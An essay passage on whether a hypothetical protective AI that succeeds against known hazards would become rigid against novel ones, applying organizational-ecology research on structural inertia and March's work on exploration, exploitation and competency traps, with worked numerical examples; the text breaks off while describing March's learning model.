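# Structural Inertia and Competency Traps: Would a Protective AI Become Rigid Against New Hazards?

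## What is a protective AI, and what would it mean for one to become rigid?

A protective AI, or guardian, is an advanced AI system with lasting responsibility for protecting humanity from large-scale hazards such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and hostile AI systems. No such system exists. The idea comes from the literature on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects). Several writers in that field hope that people will one day build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task), align it with human intentions, and use it against every other danger.

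Research on organizations gives a reason to worry about this plan even if alignment succeeds. Firms and agencies that have done one task reliably for years often find it hard to take up another. A protective AI with a long record of success might have the same difficulty.

### The case for a guardian

Proponents argue that technology keeps making mass destruction cheaper and easier, and that some disasters would leave nobody able to learn from them. They hope a protective AI could foresee such dangers, prepare defences and watch the whole world at once, which no human institution can do.

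The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of the premise in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned acts, the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means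 the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His own remedy relies on human institutions, namely extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. He insists that these must be in place beforehand, because the warning time could be as short as hours or days. He does not propose that an AI should run them. Proponents of a guardian AI add that step, arguing that human organizations could never forecast all the dangers, develop all the defences and keep up the monitoring. In the most ambitious version, the guardian eliminates every existential risk in advance and caps the intelligence of all other systems so that none can rival it.

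A guardian of that kind would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. The machine could be inconspicuous, enforcing a few background conditions for security and otherwise leaving people alone. A singleton could end arms races and similar contests that independent states cannot end by themselves, but it would also concentrate risk in one institution. When one state among many stagnates, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, and ideas from elsewhere filter in. A singleton that went wrong would have no neighbours to correct it in these ways.

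A guardian could be less powerful or less permanent than this. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a system only somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would block dangerous technologies while humanity worked out how to manage the arrival of much greater machine intelligence, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. (The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers preventing that arrival permanently.) Goertzel deliberately makes the system resist change, giving it strong inhibitions against modifying its goals or rapidly modifying its own intelligence. He accepts the drawback that it could not make itself dramatically more capable. As a safeguard, he adds a mandate to listen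 to thoughtful humans who suggest that it has misread its goals, but he concedes that it might misread this mandate too.

In a comment reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Duration of the time of perils*, Carl Shulman suggests that the same AI police systems might enforce treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years. The hope that AI could protect humanity also affects the debate about how fast to build it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that if a superintelligence could reduce most other risks, delaying it leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology.

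Bernard (2023) is more sceptical in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities. He breaks down the argument that reducing existential risk, above all the risk from AI, is overwhelmingly valuable, and finds 18 premises that it may need. One group of premises requires that aligned AI be able to solve the other existential risks and keep them solved indefinitely. Bernard thinks it is reasonable to give the whole argument low credence because so many of its premises are controversial. The futures he lists in which the argument fails include one where aligned AI brings humanity safely through the present dangers but a later danger proves fatal. Keeping risks solved is much harder than solving them, because an AI that protects humanity for centuries will also face dangers its makers did not have in mind.

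### Known and novel hazards

A known hazard is a type of danger that the guardian's makers designed, trained or tested it to handle. A novel hazard is any other type of danger. A new strain of influenza is therefore a known hazard for a guardian trained on pandemics, even if nobody has seen that strain before.

One of Bostrom's examples shows that the boundary is not sharp. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 8. They assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists knew they were handling a dangerous explosive, but their calculations left out a mechanism that increased its yield.

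*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives reasons to expect hazards that nobody has imagined. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US navy's weapons well, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen does not think Leahy was foolish. Two inert lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, do not look like something that could destroy a city, and seeing the danger takes physics that hardly anyone had suspected a few decades earlier. Nielsen adds that any route to catastrophe people can describe in detail today takes no superhuman intelligence to find. A list of hazards drawn up now will therefore miss those that only a superhuman intelligence could find. He also expects superintelligence to speed up scientific discovery, including dangerous discoveries. If he is right,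 new types of hazard will arrive faster in the same period that a protective AI becomes possible.

A superintelligent guardian might not foresee every new hazard. Goertzel compares the guardian to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps, in response to the worry that people could secretly invent something smarter than it. The comparison works fairly well for plots and inventions by less capable minds, but less well for a hazard like the second lithium isotope, where the danger comes from a physical fact that the supervisor may not know either.

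### Three failures that "rigid" can name

A single hypothetical hazard is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a company sells a fertilizer coating that, in a few soils, crystallizes into a form nobody has seen before. The crystal acts as a seed, and wherever its dust settles, it turns the phosphate that crops need into a mineral their roots cannot absorb. Wind and rivers carry the dust between continents, and harvests shrink a little more each year. The guardian has spent forty years stopping pandemics, crop blights and weapons programmes, and everything in its training that spread by itself was either alive or software.

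1. The guardian may not recognize the hazard. Poor yields in one region resemble drought and in another a familiar fungus, so it files each report under a heading it already has and never treats them as one event.

2. The guardian may be unable to learn a response. It identifies the crystal and forecasts famine, but its methods for things that spread are quarantine, vaccination and the deletion of code. It runs soil experiments, and the results do not make its next attempt any better.

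3. The guardian may not change course although it knows a response. Field trials have shown that a cheap additive dissolves the crystal. Treating the world's farmland would take aircraft, chemists and computing power away from the blight programme, which has a forty-year record of success, and the guardian goes on putting its resources into blight.

All three failures end in famine, so an observer could not tell them apart by the outcome, but could by seeing what kind of help works. If the guardian had failed to recognize the hazard, an outsider could fix that by pointing to the crystal. If it understood the danger but could not learn a response, someone would need to give it the additive. If it will not change course, it already has both the warning and the remedy, so the repair has to change how it weighs its options or who can overrule it. One failure can also hide another. For example,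 if the guardian had never noticed the crystal, nobody would find out whether it was willing to change course.

A guardian that stays with an old programme is rigid only if the evidence it already had was good enough to justify a change. If the additive had been tested in two fields for one season, a careful guardian might be right to hold back from spreading it over every farm on Earth.

### Two ideas from the study of organizations

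Organizational ecology is the study of how populations of organizations, such as all the breweries or newspapers in a country, change through founding, failure and replacement. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman first stated the theory explicitly in 1977. Most earlier researchers had studied how individual organizations adapt to their surroundings, but Hannan and Freeman asked which ones survive, much as a biologist asks of variants of a species. They held that industries change largely because new organizations replace old ones that could not change fast enough. They called this slowness structural inertia and attributed it to selection itself, because selection favours organizations that perform reliably.

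The organization theorist James March popularized the distinction between exploitation and exploration, two ways in which a single organization learns. Exploitation means refining and using what is already known to work, while exploration means searching for and trying alternatives whose results are uncertain. A hospital exploits when its surgeons get faster at a familiar operation, and it explores when it sends them away to learn an unproven one. Both activities take up the same surgeons' hours. Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organization that repeats whatever has worked tends to drift towards it. This sometimes leads to a competency trap, where long practice makes an inferior method work better than a superior one that nobody has practised.

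### The question

Assume that the guardian's goals are good and that it handles known hazards well. Does that success make it worse at handling novel ones?

The first assumption sets aside the most discussed danger of advanced AI, a system that pursues aims its makers never intended. It also sets aside Nielsen's concern that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it gives to whoever directs it. These may well be larger problems than rigidity. But solving them would not remove rigidity, and a protective AI that passed every test of its intentions could still be rigid.

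"Worse" here means that the guardian's past success would itself do harm, so that it would cope less well with the phosphate crystal than a similar system with less practice at stopping blights. This is a stronger claim than that the guardian does less well against dangers it has not prepared for, which is true of any protector. Success could also help, since forty years of it might leave the guardian with laboratories, data and public trust that it could use for any purpose.

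The analogy between organizations and a protective AI has to be tested. Hannan and Freeman's theory concerns many organizations, some of which fail and are replaced by others, whereas a singleton has no competitors or successor. An agency's staff may defend their departments and careers, and a guardian may have no equivalent of either. But a guardian would have established procedures, limited resources to divide among them and past results to learn from, and the theories of learning require little more than that. Nobody appears to have applied either body of theory to a guardian in print, so each inference from firms and agencies to an AI needs its own support. Bostrom comes nearest in a passing remark from 2005, where he warns against assuming that a singleton must share the rigidity and lack of imagination that people associate with large bureaucracies. He writes that some possible singletons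 would have these traits and others might not, but he does not say what would make the difference.

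## Why would selection favour organizations that resist change?

Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection for reliability should also favour inertia, because the practices that make an established organization dependable also make it hard to change on purpose.

### From reliability to inertia

The argument starts from the premise that a formal organization is better than a crowd of volunteers at delivering the same service repeatedly, on time and to the same standard. People may value this reliability above efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, give the example of Eastern Airlines' shuttle, which guaranteed every passenger a seat and had to keep spare aircraft in reserve to honour the promise. On 12 June 1961, Eastern sent out an extra plane to carry one person. The airline lost money on the flight, but the press coverage more than made up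 for it.

A formal organization can also document how it used its resources and the rules behind its decisions. People demand this most when the work is risky. When a patient fails to recover, for example, the hospital needs to show that a licensed doctor followed an accepted procedure, and this may matter more to its standing than whether the patient recovered. By the same reasoning, an organization whose job is to prevent disasters would face strong pressure to use procedures it can defend afterwards.

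An organization can't be reliable or accountable if its people have to work out again each day who does what. Its structure has to be reproducible, meaning nearly the same from day to day. Organizations achieve this by formalizing their goals until everyone takes them for granted, and by turning work into routines that new employees can learn from their predecessors. But employees who have trained for the existing roles, and whose pay and standing depend on them, will defend those roles. A manager who wants to change a routine may also have to persuade people who have never considered doing it differently.

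In this account, rigid organizations can become more common without anyone wanting them to. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2015) point out in *Age-Related Structural Inertia* that this can happen even if no single organization becomes more rigid with age. Suppose 50 flexible and 50 rigid firms open in the same year, and 10 per cent of the flexible firms and 5 per cent of the rigid ones close each year. After 20 years, about 6 flexible and 18 rigid firms remain. The rigid share has risen from half to three-quarters, although no firm has become more rigid.

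The step from reliable results to an unchanging structure is the easiest to dispute. An airline may land its passengers on time in bad weather because its dispatchers rewrite the schedule all day. Hannan and Freeman can reply that rewriting the schedule is itself a routine, with its own staff and rules, and that the airline would become unreliable if it reorganized the dispatch office every week. This reply works, but it narrows the claim. Selection can favour organizations that vary their actions a great deal, as long as their routines for doing so stay the same.

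### Inertia is relative to the environment

Hannan and Freeman call structural inertia high when an organization reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes, so an inert organization may still change. A publisher that needs four years to reorganize is inert if its readers' habits shift every two years, but not if they shift once a generation. The publisher can also become inert without changing itself, if its readers' habits start to shift faster. If Nielsen is right that superintelligence will speed up dangerous discoveries, any institution that guards against them would become inert in the same way.

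An organization with a large repertoire of routines can also be inert, even if it responds quickly to every known hazard, because it may be slow to adapt to a new one. A fire brigade can switch within minutes from a burning house to a flooded cellar or a chemical spill, but it is choosing among existing routines by existing rules. Hannan and Freeman locate the inertia of such organizations in the repertoire and in the rules for switching. The brigade might take years to add a routine for battery fires, and its dispatchers might keep sending the ordinary crew even after a specialist crew exists.

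Some features are harder to change than others. Hannan and Freeman listed four core features:

- the organization's stated goals
- its forms of authority
- its core technology, including its equipment and its members' skills
- its marketing strategy in a broad sense, meaning the kinds of clients it serves and how it attracts resources from outside

An organization's claim on money, members and public acceptance rests on these four core features. Peripheral features, such as joint ventures or directors shared with other firms, protect the core from uncertainty or widen the organization's contacts. The theory predicts that core features rarely change and that changing them is dangerous. Peripheral features should be easier to change, and changing them should leave the organization's risk of death about the same or even lower it.

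Researchers have had trouble distinguishing core changes from peripheral ones. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2003), in *Shifting Gears, Shifting Niches*, note that one study counted a new chief executive as a peripheral change while another counted a new editor-in-chief as a core one. They add that a feature can be core in one organization and peripheral in another, even in the same industry. This ambiguity weakens the theory, because no result can count against its prediction if researchers can classify a change as peripheral after seeing that it did no harm.

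The theory also predicts that an organization changes its core features less often as it gets older, because it has had more time to formalize relationships and standardize its work. Larger organizations should also change these features less often, because they rely more on fixed roles and control systems. Complexity, the pattern of links among an organization's departments, matters mainly once a reorganization has begun. More complex organizations take longer to reorganize and are more likely to die before they finish.

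Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos offer a different explanation for the effect of age, in which individual organizations do become more rigid. They assume that people become more attached to an arrangement the longer they have lived with it. In a new organization, everyone is new. If a fifth of the staff then leave each year and newcomers replace them, the average length of service rises from zero towards about four years. As attachment grows with length of service, change slows. Each arrangement then stays in place longer, giving people more time to become attached to it.

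In this model, an organization that changes less than it could in one year will be able to change less in every later year than it otherwise could. High staff turnover counteracts this loss, because newcomers have no attachment to the old arrangements. Le Mens and colleagues do not conclude that organizations should change as much as possible, since a change can also be in the wrong direction. They also cite evidence that firms with a history of small refinements are particularly bad at changing their core, which suggests that frequent minor changes may not prepare a firm well for a major one.

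### What a reorganization does to the risk of death

New organizations often die young. Their staff are learning unfamiliar jobs alongside people they do not yet know, and customers have little reason to trust them. Hannan and Freeman argued that an established organization exposes itself to the same dangers when it rebuilds its core, because it gives up the routines and relationships that had made it safer than a newcomer. They expressed the idea with a formula for an organization's yearly death rate:

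death rate = a + b·exp(−g·age)

Here *a* is a background rate that never goes away, *b* is the extra rate at birth, and *g* sets how quickly it fades. A core reorganization sets the age back towards zero.

Some invented values show what this implies. Let a = 0.02, b = 0.10 and g = 0.3. The death rate is 0.12 a year at founding and has dropped to about 0.025 by age 10. To find the risk over five years, add up the death rate across the period and call the total H. The probability of dying is then 1 − exp(−H). For an organization that goes from age 10 to age 15,

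H = 5a + (b/g)·[exp(−10g) − exp(−15g)] = 0.100 + 0.013 = 0.113,

which gives a risk of about 11 per cent. If it reorganizes at age 10 and its clock goes back to zero, the second term grows to 0.259, H becomes 0.359, and the risk is about 30 per cent. The organization has nearly tripled its chance of dying in order to get a structure that is no worse than the old one.

Now suppose the environment shifts and the old structure no longer suits it, so *a* rises to 0.10 for an organization that doesn't change. Its five-year risk is now about 40 per cent. A new structure that fits the changed environment keeps *a* at 0.02, and adopting it still carries a five-year risk of 30 per cent, so reorganizing is now safer.

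In between, an organization is right to keep its structure even as its position gets worse. Short horizons favour inertia because the extra danger of a fresh start fades with time, while the danger of a bad fit continues. With these numbers, an organization that looks five years ahead should reorganize only if the background rate for its old structure rises above about 0.07. For one that looks ten years ahead, the threshold is about 0.05.

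The example leaves out the period of reorganization, when the old routines have stopped working and the new ones have not started. If that period alone carried a one-in-seven chance of failure, it would cancel the whole advantage of reorganizing in the changed environment. The formula may also exaggerate how safe old organizations are, and therefore how much they lose if reorganizing makes them as likely to fail as new ones. Kelly and Amburgey found no evidence that young airlines failed more often than old ones, although they lacked records of the earliest foundings. Other researchers have found that the risk of failure increases with age.

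### How one change sets off others

Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003) later rebuilt the theory in *Cascading Organizational Change*. They no longer see a reason to limit it to a fixed list of core features. In their account, the danger of a change depends on how many other changes it sets off.

An organization's architecture can be described as a set of rules about who does what, who controls whom, and how money and rewards are shared. When one department changes such a rule, the departments below it may find that their existing practices now break the rules. Each one looks for an adjustment close to its current practices and adopts the first that restores compliance. That adjustment can put departments further down in breach, which continues the cascade.

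General Motors went through this after 1920, when it adopted Alfred Sloan's plan for a company of partly independent divisions. Sloan later wrote that nobody could tell from the plan exactly what the divisions would remain responsible for and what the centre would coordinate. The company had to change its product policy, methods of coordination and financial policy, one after another, to fit the new structure.

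Intricacy and viscosity increase the total time that units spend reorganizing in a cascade. Intricacy is the density and complexity of the connections among units, and viscosity is the time a unit typically takes to adjust. Suppose head office changes one rule, which puts three departments in breach, and each department's adjustment then puts two more teams in breach. If each of these nine units takes two months to adjust, the organization spends 18 unit-months reorganizing, even though the process might last only four months on the calendar.

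The damage comes from missed opportunities. Suppose each unit meets one opportunity a month and misses one in ten when working normally but half while reorganizing. Over those 18 unit-months, the organization misses about nine opportunities instead of about two. In the model, missing opportunities leaves an organization with fewer resources, which raises its risk of death. Hannan and colleagues prove from these assumptions that the expected harm of a change grows with both intricacy and viscosity. The danger of core change, a premise in the 1984 theory, follows here from how the parts of an organization depend on one another.

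In an extension of the model, leaders cannot see all of these connections. The three theorists call this opacity. If head office in the example knows about the three departments but not about the six teams, it expects 6 unit-months of disruption and gets 18. It will approve reorganizations that are worth 6 unit-months of disruption but not 18.

An organization's culture can prolong the disruption further. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll use "asperity" to mean the share of officially permitted arrangements that the culture rules out. If the rules allow ten pay schemes but the staff would tolerate only four, asperity is 0.6. When managers at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's proposed relaxing the company's limit on the ratio of highest to lowest pay, they met strong cultural opposition.

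Leaders can badly misjudge the harm a reorganization will do, as Xerox's did in 1999. While profits were rising, the company merged 36 administrative centres into three and simultaneously reassigned its 15,000 sales staff from regions to industries. Billing errors multiplied, and sales staff spent much of their time fixing them instead of getting to know their new customers, many of whom went elsewhere. Within 18 months, the losses had led to the new chief executive's removal. Heidelberger and Canon had also begun to compete with Xerox's most expensive copiers in those months, so the losses were not all due to the reorganization.

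Opacity strengthens selection for inertia because hidden connections within an organization always lead its leaders to underestimate the cost of reorganizing. The organizations that reorganize most readily therefore take on the most projects that cost more than they return. They die more often, leaving those that seldom try. The strength of this effect depends on how much leaders fail to see. If they could see the full cost, they would start only the worthwhile reorganizations, and readiness to reorganize would be an advantage.

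### Do organizations change less as they get older?

Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 American airlines from 1962 to 1985. The period includes the deregulation of October 1978, which ended forty years of federal control over which airlines could enter or leave the industry and what they charged. They recorded four changes of strategy: widening the range of things an airline carried (passengers, mail, parcels and heavy freight), narrowing that range, buying into other lines of business, and selling them off.

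After Kelly and Amburgey controlled for each airline's earlier changes, older airlines were less likely to narrow what they carried and less likely to expand into other businesses, as the theory predicts. Age made no clear difference to the other two kinds of change. Larger airlines were less likely to widen what they carried, but size did not matter for the other three kinds of change.

Two earlier studies of organizations in Toronto had found the opposite. Singh, Tucker and Meinhard studied 389 voluntary organizations and Baum studied 756 day care centres, and in both studies older organizations were more likely to change their core features. Kelly and Amburgey point out that both kinds of organization were fairly new at the time, whereas airlines had existed for decades. They suggest that inertia may take longer to set in than a young industry has existed. That would reconcile the results,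 but they proposed it after the results were known, and three populations are too few to test it.

The effect of deregulation is harder to interpret. Kelly and Amburgey expected the airlines to change strategy more often afterwards, but the airlines did so less often. The drop was clearest for moves into other businesses, where the coefficient was −2.10 with a standard error of 0.46. Kelly and Amburgey counted this against the theory. But Hannan and Freeman had defined inertia as changing more slowly than the environment, and an industry that changes strategy less often during its greatest upheaval in forty years seems to fit that definition well. The four measures of strategic change also missed much of what the airlines did after 1978, including introducing complicated fares, frequent-flyer schemes, lower pay scales for new staff and networks built around hubs. On a wider definition of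 strategy, the airlines might not look inert at all.

The Toronto studies leave unclear how organizations react to upheaval. The voluntary organizations changed more during two periods of new legislation, but the day care centres changed less when capital became more expensive for small businesses. These results need not conflict, because a new law can force an organization to change, whereas more expensive capital can leave it unable to afford to.

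Kelly and Amburgey also found that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, a pattern they call momentum. This held for all four kinds of change. They suggest that organizations are often inert in their direction of change, continuing a past trend after the environment has changed. A company that buys a new subsidiary every year, for example, may be inert in this sense even though it keeps changing.

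The evidence for momentum has since become less secure. *Dynamics of Organizational Inertia, Routines, and Adaptation* describes a 2008 study in which Beck, Brüderl and Woywode found that organizations became less likely to change as their past changes accumulated. They argue that an organization that has already changed a lot has less left to fix. Almost all earlier researchers had found the reverse. Lasting differences between firms may explain part of the disagreement. If some firms have restless managers, those firms will change often, and the data will show momentum even if no change made the next one more likely.

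The most direct evidence on age comes from Sørensen and Stuart's 2000 study of semiconductor and biotechnology firms, which found that older firms patented more. But their patents had less influence on later inventions, cited older work, and stayed closer to what the firm had done before. The older firms were producing more but exploring less, so a simple count of patents would have made them look more innovative.

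Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos reanalysed the biotechnology data to measure how fast each firm was changing. They used 440 yearly observations of the 61 firms that had applied for a patent before 1987. They described each patent by the technical subclasses of the earlier patents it cited, out of 2,458 possible subclasses, and measured how far a year's new patents shifted the firm's whole collection. Between ages 5 and 10, the yearly shift fell by about 3.3 subclasses when they compared each firm with its own past, and by about 1.1 when they compared firms within the same year. The decline flattened out towards age 20, beyond which there were hardly any data.

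Both figures support the prediction that older firms change more slowly, but they differ threefold, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The measure also tends to fall as a firm accumulates patents, even if the firm stays equally inventive, because it averages over the firm's entire collection. A new patent that differs from everything earlier by 10 subclasses counts as a shift of 2 for a firm with four earlier patents but only 0.5 for a firm with nineteen. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos adjusted for the number of patents and report that the result holds under other ways of calculating speed, which reduces this concern but does not entirely remove it.

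A slower firm may also have chosen to move slowly. Patents show how fast a firm changed, but the theory is about how fast it could have changed. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos therefore assume that biotechnology firms always change about as fast as they can, because being first to patent a drug is so valuable. They also assume that a firm's patents reflect its internal structure. They consider both assumptions reasonable for this industry but acknowledge that they did not test them.

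### Does reorganizing kill organizations?

The prediction that core change is dangerous has held up better than the predictions about age and size, though not in every study. Singh, House and Tucker tested it on voluntary organizations in 1986. Changes of service area and sponsor raised the death rate, but changes of goals and structure did not. Replacing the chief executive, which they classed as a peripheral change, was associated with a lower death rate. Three of the eight core changes that Haveman examined among Californian savings and loan associations raised the risk of failure.

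None of the four changes of strategy had a statistically significant effect on failure among Kelly and Amburgey's airlines. They concluded that their results cast further doubt on the prediction that such changes raise the risk of failure, and suggested that organizations which change repeatedly may develop routines for doing it. However, their data could not rule out a substantial effect, because the analysis covered 62 failures and most airlines had made few changes or none. For airlines that sold off other businesses, the estimated effect on the failure rate was 0.72 with a standard error of 0.56, which fits a large increase in risk about as well as no increase.

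A much larger study, published by Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett in 1993, supports the theory. It covered 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. The risk of failure rose immediately after a change and then declined with time, as we would expect if reorganizing makes an organization vulnerable in the way a new one is. A change also made another change of the same type more likely, but this effect faded too. Two of the three researchers had written or co-written the airline study, so they were unlikely to be trying to rescue the theory. The effects of a change also depended on how old the newspaper was when it made the change.

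Dobrev, Kim and Carroll reached a similar conclusion about American car makers between 1885 and 1981. They found that moving to a new position in the range of car technology raised a firm's risk of failure. They also report that most studies of core change agree with the basic prediction, and that such changes damage performance at least for a time.

Making a change can affect an organization's risk of failure differently from ending up somewhere new. A car maker might double its risk of failure while it retools its factories, then face a lower risk than before because it now builds cars that people want. A study that only compares firms that changed with firms that did not will mix the two effects. If the harm of the move and the benefit of the new position are about equal, it will find that change makes no difference, which may explain some of the null results.

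Firms also often reorganize because they are already in trouble, and some of them would have died anyway, so reorganization may look more dangerous than it is. Among the Finnish newspapers, the danger peaked right after a change and then faded. That fits the theory, but it would also happen if failing newspapers tried a last change shortly before they closed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare organizations that were equally healthy when some of them began to reorganize.

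## How can success with one method prevent the search for a better one?

March and his co-authors described how an organization that sensibly repeats what has worked can become less and less likely to try anything else. Unlike selection, this process doesn't require organizations to compete or die, so it could affect even a guardian without competitors.

### How practice favours an inferior method

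Organizations get better at what they repeat. Research on aircraft factories in the 1930s and 1940s found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the number already built rose. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, give the usual formula:

Cₙ = C₁ × n^(−a)

Here C₁ is the labour cost of the first airframe, Cₙ is the cost of the nth, and *a* is a constant. If *a* is 0.32, the cost falls by about a fifth each time total output doubles. The formula fits many other products reasonably well, though the speed of learning varies widely between industries.

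It is hard to compare two methods fairly when an organization has practised one more than the other, because results depend on both the quality of the method and the organization's experience with it. Levitt and March describe a competency trap, in which an organization gets good results with an inferior procedure and keeps using it, so it never gains enough experience with a superior procedure to make the switch worthwhile.

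Suppose a method's payoff equals its potential (what it yields at full competence) multiplied by the organization's competence at it, a number between 0 and 1. Each use of a method closes a fifth of the remaining gap to full competence at that method. Method A has a potential of 10, and the organization starts with a competence of 0.6 at it. Method B has a potential of 15, but the organization starts with a competence of only 0.3.

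At the start, A yields 6 and B yields 4.5. An organization that always picks the method that currently yields more will choose A. This raises its competence at A to 0.68, so A now yields 6.8 while B still yields 4.5. The difference grows each time the organization uses A, so it never tries B, although B would eventually yield 50% more than A.

Now suppose the organization has mastered A, which pays 10 every time, and considers switching to B.

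| Use of B | Payoff from B | Total from B | Total from staying with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 19.4 | 30 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 29.0 | 40 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 39.7 | 50 |
| 6 | 11.6 | 51.3 | 60 |
| 7 | 12.2 | 63.5 | 70 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 76.3 | 80 |
| 9 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 90 |
| 10 | 13.6 | 103.1 | 100 |

B yields more than A from its fifth use, but by then the organization's total is 11 lower than if it had stayed with A, and it does not catch up until the tenth use. An organization that expects only eight more uses is right to stay with A.

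For a beginner with the original competences in both methods, B's total overtakes A's by the fourth use, and the shortfall never exceeds 1.7. Mastering A therefore lengthened the wait for B to pull ahead from four uses to ten and made the worst shortfall more than six times as large.

An organization that has mastered A can still do everything the beginner can, including switching to B on the same day and collecting the same payoffs. Its skill makes it worse off only if that skill leads to worse choices, for example because the organization compares only today's payoffs. A guardian that chose well would therefore lose nothing by having practised.

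The trap mostly affects moderate improvements. An organization that compares current payoffs would choose B at the start if B's potential were above 20, but once it had mastered A, B's potential would have to be above 33. Levitt and March therefore expect that organizations will usually abandon an old routine if a new one is much better. They add that fast learning within the new routine reduces the danger. If each use of B closed half the gap instead of a fifth, an organization that had mastered A would recover its losses from switching by the fourth use. Fast learning about which routine to use has the opposite effect, because an organization that decides after one or two tries will drop B before it has become any good at it.

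Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples. Few people ever practised the alternatives in such cases, so it is hard to show that any of them was better. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that the evidence for the Dvorak keyboard, the alternative usually proposed, was weak.

The same reasoning may apply to a guardian, though this is an inference. If it does, the trap is most dangerous where the old method partly works. Quarantine does not dissolve the phosphate crystal described earlier, so a guardian that judged quarantine by its effect on the crystal would have every reason to abandon it. But if washing lorries at the border slowed the spread of the dust a little, the guardian could keep improving the washing for years and never investigate soil chemistry.

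### Why exploration gets less credit than it deserves

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, argues that the returns to exploration are less certain than those to exploitation, come later, and arise further from the people who did the work. For example, if a drug company's engineers improve the coating on an existing tablet, the same factory saves money within months. Chemists looking for a new class of drug will probably find nothing, and if they succeed, the profits may arrive fifteen years later in a department that has not yet been created.

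Managers who learn from results will therefore learn the value of refinement quickly and accurately, but the value of exploration slowly and vaguely, even if they are neither lazy nor timid. Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, add that most new ideas are bad, and that even a good one tends to perform poorly until people have some experience with it. An organization that judges new ideas by their early results will reject most of the good ones too.

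Success can also stop the search before anyone compares alternatives. Many theories of organizations assume that managers look for new methods only when results fall below a target. In the example, an organization with a target of 8 would be satisfied from its fifth use of A and would have no reason to find out about B. Targets also tend to move towards recent results, so an organization seldom stays dissatisfied for long. Levinthal and March suggest that a quickly rising target can break the trap.

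It may be hard to set a rising target for a protective AI. A company that made a profit of ten million can aim for twelve, but an AI whose target is to prevent every catastrophe fully meets it in any year without one, and that result gives it no reason to look for better methods. Its makers could instead set targets for something that can keep improving, such as how fast it handles invented hazards in exercises.

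Bad luck can end exploration too. In 2001 Jerker Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a stove lid again, even a cold one.

Suppose a familiar method always yields 8, while a new one yields either 20 or 0 with equal probability. The new method is better because it yields 10 on average. An organization tries it and keeps using it as long as its average result so far is at least 8. Half of organizations get 0 on the first try and give up. Another eighth get 20 followed by two zeros, and give up after the third try. So after three tries, five in eight organizations have rejected the better method, even though they all recorded their results correctly.

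The mistake lasts because an organization that gives up on a new method after unlucky early results stops learning about it, so nothing corrects its low opinion. If the early results are lucky, the organization keeps using the method, and later results correct its exaggerated opinion. This creates a bias against new methods whose results vary a lot, but not against one that returns 10 every time.

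Patience helps a great deal. If every organization tried the new method ten times before judging it, only about 17 per cent would reject it. Ten tries are feasible for an advertising campaign but may not be for an untested way of containing an epidemic. Denrell and Le Mens have examined whether learners with foresight would avoid the bias.

Sticking to familiar methods also has an advantage, because practice usually makes results more reliable as well as better on average. The value of that reliability depends on the organization's goal. March considers an organization competing against identical rivals, where only the best performer wins. Against one rival, a higher average always helps and variability makes no difference. Against several, variability starts to help, because only an exceptional result can win. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the average stops mattering.

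Variability is harmful when the aim is to avoid coming last. A protective AI's aim seems closer to this, because one terrible outcome could outweigh any number of excellent ones. It would then have a better reason than most firms to prefer familiar methods, at least against familiar hazards.

### A model in which everybody comes to agree

March also built a simple computer model to show how an organization can learn its way into rigidity. The model works as follows:

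1. Reality consists of 30 dimensions, each set at random to 1 or −1.
2. Fifty people each hold a belief about every dimension. The belief is 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion), chosen at random. The organization also has a code, meaning its shared procedures and received wisdom, which starts at 0 on every dimension.
3. In each period, wherever the code holds an opinion that differs from a person's, that person adopts the code's opinion with probability p₁.
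4. In the same period, the code moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs match reality on more dimensions than the code does. Where that majority disagrees with the code, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k. Here k is the number of these better-informed people who disagree with the code, minus the number who do not.

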